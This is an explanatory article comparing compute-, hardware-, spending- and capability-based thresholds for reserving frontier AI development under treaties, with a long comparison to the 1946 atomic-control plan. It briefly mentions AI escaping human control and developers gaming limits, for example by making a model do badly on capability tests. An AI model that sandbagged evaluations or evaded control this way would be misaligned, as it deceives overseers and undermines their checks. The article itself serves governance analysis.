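# Input-based and capability-based criteria for reserving frontier AI development

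## What does it mean to reserve AI development?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers expect this work to become dangerous on an international scale, because future models could escape human control, help small groups build weapons of mass destruction or upset the balance between major powers. Some of them have proposed that governments hand the most dangerous part of the work to an international body and leave the rest open to companies, universities and states. The part handed over is called a *reserved activity*, which only the international body, or someone it authorises, may carry out. A full ban is the extreme case, in which even the international body may not do the work.

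Every proposal to reserve AI development needs a criterion for which work to reserve. An *input-based criterion* uses what goes into development, such as arithmetic operations, chips, cluster size or money spent. A *capability-based criterion* uses what a model can do, as shown by tests or forecast before anyone builds it. Inputs are easier to count, but capabilities are closer to what people fear, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the gap between the two.

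### Scrutiny, licence and reservation

Lawmakers also use thresholds to regulate AI development without reserving it. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both rely on thresholds of training computation, according to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024). A developer who crosses such a threshold takes on extra duties, such as reporting or testing, but can continue the work.

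A developer that reaches a licensing threshold cannot proceed until an authority agrees. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would have an authority approve training runs before they start.

When AI development is reserved, other developers cannot apply for permission to do it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published in 2023 by the London AI company Conjecture, proposes giving a single facility the sole right to do advanced research beyond a defined capability level. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of cognitive work.) Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a coalition of mostly democratic countries, led by the United States, ban frontier training runs outside one joint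 project. Other proposals combine a ban with an approval requirement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid all training above a *strict threshold*, require approval and oversight for runs between that and a lower *monitored threshold*, and leave smaller runs alone.

A threshold needs to be more accurate for reservation than for the other uses. It can be crude if crossing it only starts an inquiry, because officials can clear a harmless model. A licensing authority can also correct for its errors case by case. Under reservation, nobody reviews individual cases. Work above the threshold is closed to every company and government, however careful, and work below it goes ahead without permission. If the drafters set the threshold too low, they restrict useful research to a monopoly, and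 if they set it too high, they leave dangerous work to rivals who each believe that the treaty protects them.

The line also has to work between states. A national regulator can compel a company to answer questions and can rewrite a threshold next year. Parties to a treaty have to interpret the line in the same way and find out whether the others have crossed it, possibly without much trust. Revising the line is also difficult, because tightening it takes laboratories and investments out of national hands after governments have come to depend on them. Finally, a reservation has to take effect before development begins, because a trained model is a file, and once a forbidden one exists, someone can copy it.

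### How a frontier model is made

Most proposals fasten on computation, or *compute*. The unit is the floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures the size of a training run. *FLOP/s*, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster, which is a large number of chips that fast links join into one machine. Researchers often state the size of a cluster in *H100-equivalents*, after a chip made by Nvidia that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. The quantities are related as follows:

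training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × share of that speed in actual use × running time in seconds

A developer that runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their top speed uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer with 1,000 chips could do the same run in 1,000 days. A limit in FLOP therefore restricts a particular run, while a limit in FLOP/s restricts the equipment, whatever its owner does with it. Equipment on the scale of 10,000 H100s is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts, and they describe satellite surveillance as reliable above that level.

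The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In *pre-training*, they feed the model enormous quantities of this data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

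*Post-training* refines the base model. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a system with tools, filters and an interface, and release it to customers or use it inside the company. They continue to update it after release, generally without repeating pre-training.

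*Inference compute* is the computation that a model uses when it is run after training. Models that reason at length before they answer use far more of it than older models did, and they solve harder problems as a result. Until recently, progress came mostly from bigger pre-training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute. A threshold based only on pre-training compute would not count either of these.

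Developers can also reduce the amount of compute they need. *Algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods and data, lowers the compute required for a given capability. So does *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it quickly spreads capabilities to people who could never have paid for the original training run.

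### What each criterion looks at

An input-based criterion applies to the early part of this process, because the chips and cluster must be in place before training starts and the developer plans the size of the run in advance. The criterion gives no information about what the model will be able to do. Two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability if one team has better data or methods.

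A capability-based criterion applies to what the resulting model can do. This is mainly measured by a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into a defended network or guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. Several AI companies already tie their own safety measures to such tests. The outcome depends partly on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. A poor score can mean that the model is weak, or that the testers gave it bad tools and too little time. These tests require an existing model, so anyone applying a capability criterion before training has to forecast what the model will be able to do.

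Proposals for outright reservation tend to define the danger by capability but enforce the rule through inputs. Conjecture would reserve research beyond a capability level and enforce this with a global moratorium on training runs above a set amount of compute. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AI has reached that point. But Forethought's ban on outside work covers frontier training runs, which begin long before a committee would have anything to judge. Both proposals depend on the compute threshold roughly matching the capability level.

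### The line of 1946

The idea of reserving part of a technology comes from the first months of the atomic age. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority as chairman. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

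The consultants first looked for a workable system of inspection but concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have had to judge intentions inside legal plants. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would have needed about 300 inspectors. The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous steps itself. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states that under this plan "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

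*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* opposed giving the Authority a complete monopoly, which "would be hard to live under" and might in time cause enough irritation to lose the plan its support. It therefore separated safe activities from dangerous ones. An activity was safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, with little supervision and without any reliance on the operators' good intentions. It was dangerous if, either as built or after "subtle alterations", it offered a solution to any one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons: supplying raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 (the materials that fission in a bomb) in suitable quality and quantity, and using those materials to make weapons. A mine therefore counted as dangerous, even though nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone.

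An activity could be made safer by using less material than a weapon requires or by *denaturing* the material, which means mixing the explosive material with another isotope that has the same chemical properties, so that ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Denatured material still works in a reactor but does not readily work in a bomb. The consultants regarded an installation as safe if its material was denatured and there was too little of it for a weapon, provided the installation did not itself make large amounts of suitable material. If the material was denatured or too little for a weapon, but not both, the installation might still count as safe with some supervision. They considered an installation dangerous if it had large amounts of material that was not denatured, or not necessarily denatured.

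| Work | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Open | No safety ground for a limit |
| Small research reactors on denatured material | Licensed, with light inspection | Too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Large power reactors on denatured material | Licensed, with supervision of design and operation | Diversion would be conspicuous and take two or three years |
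| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Reserved | Raw material |
| Enrichment of uranium-235 | Reserved | Fissionable material |
| Plutonium reactors and separation plants | Reserved | Fissionable material |
| Research and development in atomic explosives | Reserved | Weapon-making |

The open and licensed work depended on the reserved work. Safe reactors could not make their own fuel, and the consultants reckoned that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, where the Authority made the fuel. Others might similarly depend on a reserved AI project. Under Forethought's proposal, for instance, countries that agree to stop frontier training would be offered restricted access to the project's models.

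The consultants warned that the line would need constant re-examination because "it will not stay fixed", and they thought an agency could deserve confidence only if it was fit to do this. This was one reason they wanted the Authority to do its own research, including research on explosives. If some other material turned out to be usable in weapons, they thought the Authority should be the first to know.

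Time magazine called the report's passage on denaturing its "heart & soul", and many readers got the impression that a chemical trick would make atomic fuel harmless. On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after the report came out, the State Department (1946) released a correction by twelve scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, both consultants on the original report, signed it. The scientists wrote that a system of control that relied only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. Removing the denaturant would require plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. If the plants already existed, it would take some months. In some cases, denatured material could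 still be used in a weapon, though a much less effective one.

The correction applies beyond uranium. The safety of a leased batch of denatured plutonium depended on what other plants its holder had, which an inspector could not learn by examining the batch. The nearest counterpart in AI is a model released with safeguards against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when developers publish a model's weights, others can remove its safeguards more easily and nobody can recall the model. Removing the safeguards also requires no industrial plant comparable to those at Oak Ridge.

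### Is compute indispensable in the way uranium was?

The 1946 line was based on an input. It relied on the physical fact that uranium is the only substance found in nature in any abundance that can maintain a chain reaction, so there was no way to make a bomb without it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that protection against misuse would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Thorium can also yield explosive material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process, so the consultants put it under control as a margin against leaks. By December the United Nations had accepted the same premise in the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946).

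*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sought arrangements that would hold for "the next decade or two", which did not require certainty about physics. It judged that existing knowledge offered "firm anchor points" for a system of control. It wrongly ruled out fusion on earth for the foreseeable future, and the United States exploded a thermonuclear device in 1952. The line it drew at uranium would still have worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

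Supporters of compute controls often say that compute could play a similar role for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, arguing that compute largely determines what an AI can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each depends on an input that is difficult to produce and that governments could regulate. The comparison is strong in practical terms, since the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium ore ever was. As Koopmanschap and Barten recount, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips, and only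 three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

But "indispensable" can mean two things. No one can train a large model without compute, which is as certain as the need for uranium. A dividing line requires the stronger claim that a given danger needs at least some known quantity. For a bomb, nuclear properties set a minimum mass of material, which clever design can reduce only so far. No such minimum is known for AI. Scher and colleagues, who build their treaty on compute limits, acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that models trained at a fixed scale become more capable every year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), probably the best-known case for governing compute, acknowledges that controls may influence when a capability becomes available, and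 to whom, without determining whether it becomes available at all.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that if someone can make an existing model dangerous by fine-tuning it, the dangerous amount of compute is whatever the fine-tuning takes, which may be very little. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that policymakers have treated compute as a measure of weapons risk because it is a bottleneck for frontier research, which does not follow. This objection is strongest against controls aimed at weapons and weaker against a treaty aimed at superintelligence, because the feared system is itself the product of frontier research.

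Another difference is that each bomb needs its own supply of uranium, whereas a trained model can be copied for almost nothing and takes much less computing power to run than to train. One model trained in breach of a compute line can therefore supply any number of users. The economic cost of a monopoly was also low in 1946, because uranium and thorium had little commercial use, whereas AI chips support a very large industry. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, collects other objections to the comparison, including that AI is digital and hard to detect and that private companies do much of the research. She still defends the comparison, partly because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

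Like uranium, compute is scarce, physical and countable, which makes it a practical basis for a limit. These properties are less permanent in compute because they depend on how the industry is organised, and the amount of compute that matters changes with the state of the art. A compute limit may still be the best one available, but its drafters cannot expect it to go unrevised for a decade or two.

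### Five tests for a line

Barnard and colleagues listed six features of an adequate plan. Three concern the institution more than the line. The institution should promote beneficial uses, reduce national rivalry and leave no country badly exposed if the arrangement collapses. The other three bear directly on where to draw the line. Enforcement must be manageable, danger signals must come early enough for other nations to act, and the plan must be able to cope with new dangers. For AI, the same concerns break down into five tests.

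*Fit with the danger* is the degree to which a line encloses the dangerous work and little else. The uranium line enclosed the dangerous work, since every path to a bomb involved uranium, but it also enclosed every harmless mine. A line on AI can fail in both ways at once if it catches a large, harmless model and misses a small, dangerous one.

The developer and the authority also need *advance knowledge*, meaning that they can tell before a project starts which side of the line it falls on. A company can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run. It is much less certain that the company can predict what the resulting model will do, and a capability line that applies before training works only if such predictions are possible.

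*Verifiability* is the extent to which outsiders can confirm compliance. A government may be sure that its own laboratories comply but be unable to prove it to a rival. Sastry and colleagues describe the usual obstacle, which is that checks on chips and workloads tend to expose sensitive information the inspected side wants to protect, a problem that is worst where trust is low. The Atomic Development Authority would have eased this problem because the existence of any plant outside its control would itself have been illegal. Data centres are legal and common, so an AI inspector may have to find out what their chips are being used for.

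*Resistance to gaming* is how hard it is to obtain the forbidden result while formally complying with the rule. The phrase "subtle alterations" was an early attempt to address this, as it classed a reactor by what its owner could turn it into with minor changes. An AI developer might split up a training run to stay under a compute limit, or make a model do badly on a capability test.

The remaining test is *lag*, the time between an activity and the capabilities it yields. A long lag gives other states time to respond to a violation. The consultants could call a large power reactor safe because anyone who diverted its fuel would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. The April correction mattered because it showed that this interval might shrink to months. With AI, the interval is short and its end is uncertain. Pre-training takes weeks or months, and a finished model can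 keep gaining abilities from post-training, better tools and more inference compute. A run that was lawful when it ended may therefore yield a forbidden capability a year later, without another large run to detect.

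## Which inputs can the line be drawn on?

An input-based criterion can measure the computation used to develop a model, the hardware that performs it, or the money spent on both. The choice of input determines who has to measure it and how early they can do so.

### Total training compute

The most common candidate is the total number of operations that go into training a model. The developer counts them, and can estimate the total before training starts from the planned size of the model and its training data. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a standard approximation is:

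training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training data

A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and then only that part counts toward the total. After the run, a company that rented out the chips can check the figure against its records of how many chips ran and for how long.

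The total still depends on the rules for counting. Chips can use numbers of different precision, and an operation on 8-bit numbers is less demanding than one on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Drafters also have to decide which work counts as part of a training run. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run more broadly to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches for good training settings.

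The widest rule comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes hard caps on computation to prevent superintelligence. An appendix on the essay's website counts every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. This includes data preparation and the work of any other AI model that supplied data, traced back until a human made a significant change. A distilled model's total would therefore include its teacher's compute. This closes an obvious loophole, but the developer may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model.

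### The case for counting training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. Their first reason is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, which show that a model's *loss*, the amount of error in its predictions, falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and people also rely on them more, so their failures can do more harm too.

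The other reasons for using training compute are practical. A developer can calculate it cheaply, estimate it before training and confirm it before release. Outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without learning trade secrets. Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is fairly hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods generally gets a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares universities and small companies.

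Heim and Koessler consider direct estimates of risk, capability tests and *effective compute*, which adjusts the raw count for better methods, to be closer measures of danger than training compute. But all of these are much harder to measure, they argue. On the five tests, training compute is strong on advance knowledge and verifiability and weaker on fit.

This weakness matters more for reservation than for Heim and Koessler's proposal, which uses the threshold as an initial filter before regulators look at the model itself. They think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must finally take. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute as long as regulators could lift them if they proved unnecessary, but a ban doesn't allow that correction.

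Scher and colleagues base their ban on compute anyway, and they describe this as a second choice. They would prefer to limit training by the finished system's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

### Post-training compute

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. The scaling laws they rely on describe pre-training, so they see no empirical basis for including other compute. They add that fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same base model, so counting fine-tuning would require repeated measurement.

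For a reservation, the same figures support counting post-training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a step that adds 1% to the compute count can improve a model that much, a ban that leaves it out has a large gap. The argument that post-training is too small to count has also become weaker, since developers have come to rely more on it since 2024. A recital in the European Union's AI Act already counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data together.

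Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, mainly because of models that already exist. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop anyone from changing them substantially. The draft treaty therefore counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit would allow about 3% more compute, which is enough for ordinary fine-tuning but not for a large programme of reinforcement learning.

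A post-training limit would apply to many more people than a pre-training limit, because anyone with a copy of the weights can modify the model. Each of them would have to count the operations every time. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, doesn't set a numerical limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it would instead require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the same kind of licence, with automatic approval for applications that bring no significant upgrade in capability. Both licences depend on a capability criterion, because someone has to judge how much more the modified model can do.

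### Cluster speed and number of chips

A limit on equipment applies earlier than a limit on training, since the owner has to install the chips before anyone can use them. The owner declares its chips, and governments can check the declaration against chip makers' sales records. ControlAI would require a licence for any cloud company or data centre that operates above 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100s. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

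Drafters can state the limit as a speed or as a number of chips. A number of chips is easier for inspectors to check, but it allows more computing power as chips get faster, which is why Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents. Under their draft, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, as would one Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a newer system that fills a single rack. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type and quantity, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce chip transfers 14 days in advance.

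The main drawback of counting equipment is that the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. A ban on large clusters would stop companies from serving existing models to many customers, which most proposals want to allow. Scher and colleagues therefore use their chip limit to decide which clusters inspectors monitor, and the FLOP limits to decide what the owners may do with them.

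### Memory and links between chips

An equipment limit also needs to define a cluster. Otherwise an owner could spread 1,000 chips over 100 buildings, connect them and declare 100 small clusters. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so the rule does not count a neighbourhood's home computers as a cluster.

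Memory is the other supplementary measure. A chip has to hold the part of the model it is working on, and a slow chip with a large memory can be useful for training that is spread over several sites. Scher and colleagues therefore place a cluster under monitoring if its speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Inspectors can work out a cluster's memory from the specifications of its chips, but to find the speed of the links they have to look at how the owner has wired the machines, which may change.

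Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, consider both measures as possible triggers for a worldwide pause in AI training. They note that a chip's rated speed can be misleading, because a chip that is waiting for data from memory does not reach it. The ratio of arithmetic operations to memory operations shows which of the two is limiting performance. They still prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the main triggers and would keep memory and link measurements for secondary checks, because these are complex and vary too much between systems.

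Hardware could directly enforce a limit on links between chips. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, suggests chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of any cluster of them. The manufacturer would have to build in the limit before selling the chips.

### How a chip limit supports a FLOP limit

The limit of 16 H100s makes sense only together with the limits on training. Scher and colleagues chose it so that nobody could carry out a forbidden run on undeclared chips in a reasonable time. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. They assume that a developer uses 50% of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. The speed of the whole cluster is then:

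16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Dividing each training limit by this speed gives the time that a run would take:

| Limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Post-training limit | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Strict threshold | 10^24 | about 2 years |

Scher and colleagues give the first and last of these times. They accept that someone with 16 undeclared chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass the monitored threshold in a week without telling anyone. They think training on this scale probably poses minimal risk, as long as a ban on research keeps methods from improving. A forbidden run would take two years, which they think is long enough to make it impractical.

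The chip limit protects the post-training limit much less. Starting from a published model that is already well above the strict threshold, an owner of 16 undeclared H100s could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks. To make that run take two years, the chip limit would have to be between one and two H100s, and Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce. They acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to 8, which would double all the times in the table.

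The same division works for any pair of limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s. Even at full speed, a cluster at that limit would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training limit. The plan's licensing levels, 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s, have the same ratio. In both proposals, a developer that obeys the equipment limit would need years to break the training limit, although the two proposals set very different limits.

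### Company spending

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, argues that regulation of frontier AI should focus on the companies that build it more than on individual models. A company might come under the rules once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a set amount. Its accountants would calculate that spending from a budget at the start of the year and final accounts at the end.

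Spending on research and development covers salaries, data, failed experiments and post-training as well as the final training run, so a company could not get under the line by moving work from one stage of development to another. But the measure shows very little about what the company is making, and a large firm would be over the line even if all its projects were harmless. That is tolerable when crossing the line creates a duty to write reports, but it makes spending a poor basis for a reservation, which has to identify the work that others must give up.

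Spending is also hard to compare between countries, because chips and engineers cost different amounts in each and a government laboratory may have a secret budget. For a treaty, spending is probably most useful as a clue, since a sudden rise at a company might lead inspectors to look for undeclared chips.

### Limits in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which include numbers. The table below uses the figures from their comparison, with changes where the original proposals differ.

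| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training needs approval, a licence or a report above | Post-training | Equipment and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval) | Forbidden above 10^23 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents monitored |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, but see below | No separate figure | No separate figure | 10^20 FLOP/s mentioned as an example |
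| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence if capability increases | Clusters forbidden above 10^19 FLOP/s, licensed above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (report) | Included in the total | Model output forbidden above 10^20 FLOP/s, reported above 10^18 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. But when Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss thresholds, they mention 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. They focus more on how to enforce a limit than on where to set it, and suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit.

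The other entry is Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten list it in the same row as the limit on clusters in *A Narrow Path*, but the two are not equivalent. *Keep the Future Human* applies Aguirre's limit to the rate at which a model may compute when it produces output, so a company could own a larger data centre if it ran many separate models there. A separate provision in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human* requires regular permission for linked clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s.

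### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

The strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the assumptions of the 16-chip calculation, finishing a training run in 100 days would take about 120 H100s at the lowest limit and about 117,000 at the highest. The smaller number fits in a few racks, while the larger requires, as of 2025, one of the world's larger data centres.

Much of the difference comes from what each proposal's limit is meant to do. Scher and colleagues want to halt all advances in general AI before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. They set the strict threshold slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, because methods will probably improve before a treaty takes effect. They also think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, because nobody knows where the danger begins.

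Aguirre uses the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes in *Keep the Future Human* that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI "unless it is quite low". To prevent that, he relies on other measures, mainly strict legal liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and licences that depend on proof of safety. With these measures in place, the cap can be higher. *A Narrow Path* similarly adds licences to its ban, requiring them from 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the ban begins. The related brief by ControlAI would also forbid certain capabilities at any scale, including the ability to improve other AI systems.

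Different counting rules also explain some of the gap. Aguirre includes data preparation, the work of other models and the computation that produces an output, so a model would reach his limit of 10^27 FLOP sooner than if only pre-training counted. Nobody seems to have calculated how much sooner, and it would vary by model.

Even so, the figures reflect judgement more than measurement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed capping the compute that goes into AI systems. A published draft of such a treaty would have required safeguards from 10^21 FLOP and started its moratorium at 10^24. *A Narrow Path* later set its ban a thousand times higher, although methods had improved in the meantime, which on its own would have been a reason to lower the figure.

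High and low limits also have different weaknesses. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the forbidden runs need equipment that is hard to hide, but much potentially dangerous work remains legal. A limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves much less of that work legal, but the authority has to find clusters of about a hundred chips, and the ban covers models of a size that many companies have already released.

### Thresholds in US law

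US lawmakers have used compute thresholds to impose duties but not to reserve any work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler write that companies had to tell the government about current and planned development of such models, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate provision required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

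California's legislature then tried to go further with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new model, with its own obligations, if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. That is 300 times as much post-training as Scher and colleagues would permit.

The state's later law, SB 53, passed in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

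New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, as well as models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

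Both state laws therefore combine compute with money to concentrate the duties on large companies. Scher and colleagues would forbid training at a hundredth of the compute level that triggers these duties, while Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would forbid it at ten times the level that triggers them.

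## Which capabilities can the line be drawn on?

A limit on compute, chips or spending can restrict a developer without anyone knowing what its models can do. A capability-based criterion has to specify which abilities matter and what level of them is too high. Drafters can name a dangerous ability, set a threshold score on a general index, describe a harmful outcome or limit the estimated risk.

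### Four forms of capability threshold

Most AI companies name dangerous abilities, commonly cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owner has taken extra steps to secure. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

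A general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index published by the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one number. A treaty could forbid any model that scores above a set value, which might catch dangers that nobody has named in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies and found that most made almost no commitment to look for such risks. But nobody knows which index score marks the start of danger, and two models with the same score can have quite different strengths.

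In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by a harmful outcome, as AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This describes the danger exactly, but nobody can test for it directly, and only the disaster itself would prove conclusively that a model had crossed the line. Less extreme outcomes are easier to examine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes a method in which the developer lists intolerable outcomes and writes scenarios where someone misuses a model to cause them. A model crosses the line if it could "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios.

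A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm together. Aviation regulators, for instance, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For AI misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate risk as follows:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose a model leads to 10,000 extra cyberattacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $20 million. The added expected harm is $2 billion a year. The model would exceed a $1 billion limit, even if no single attack was a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point because California's SB 53 counts an incident with damage above that amount as catastrophic.

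### How a verbal threshold becomes a test

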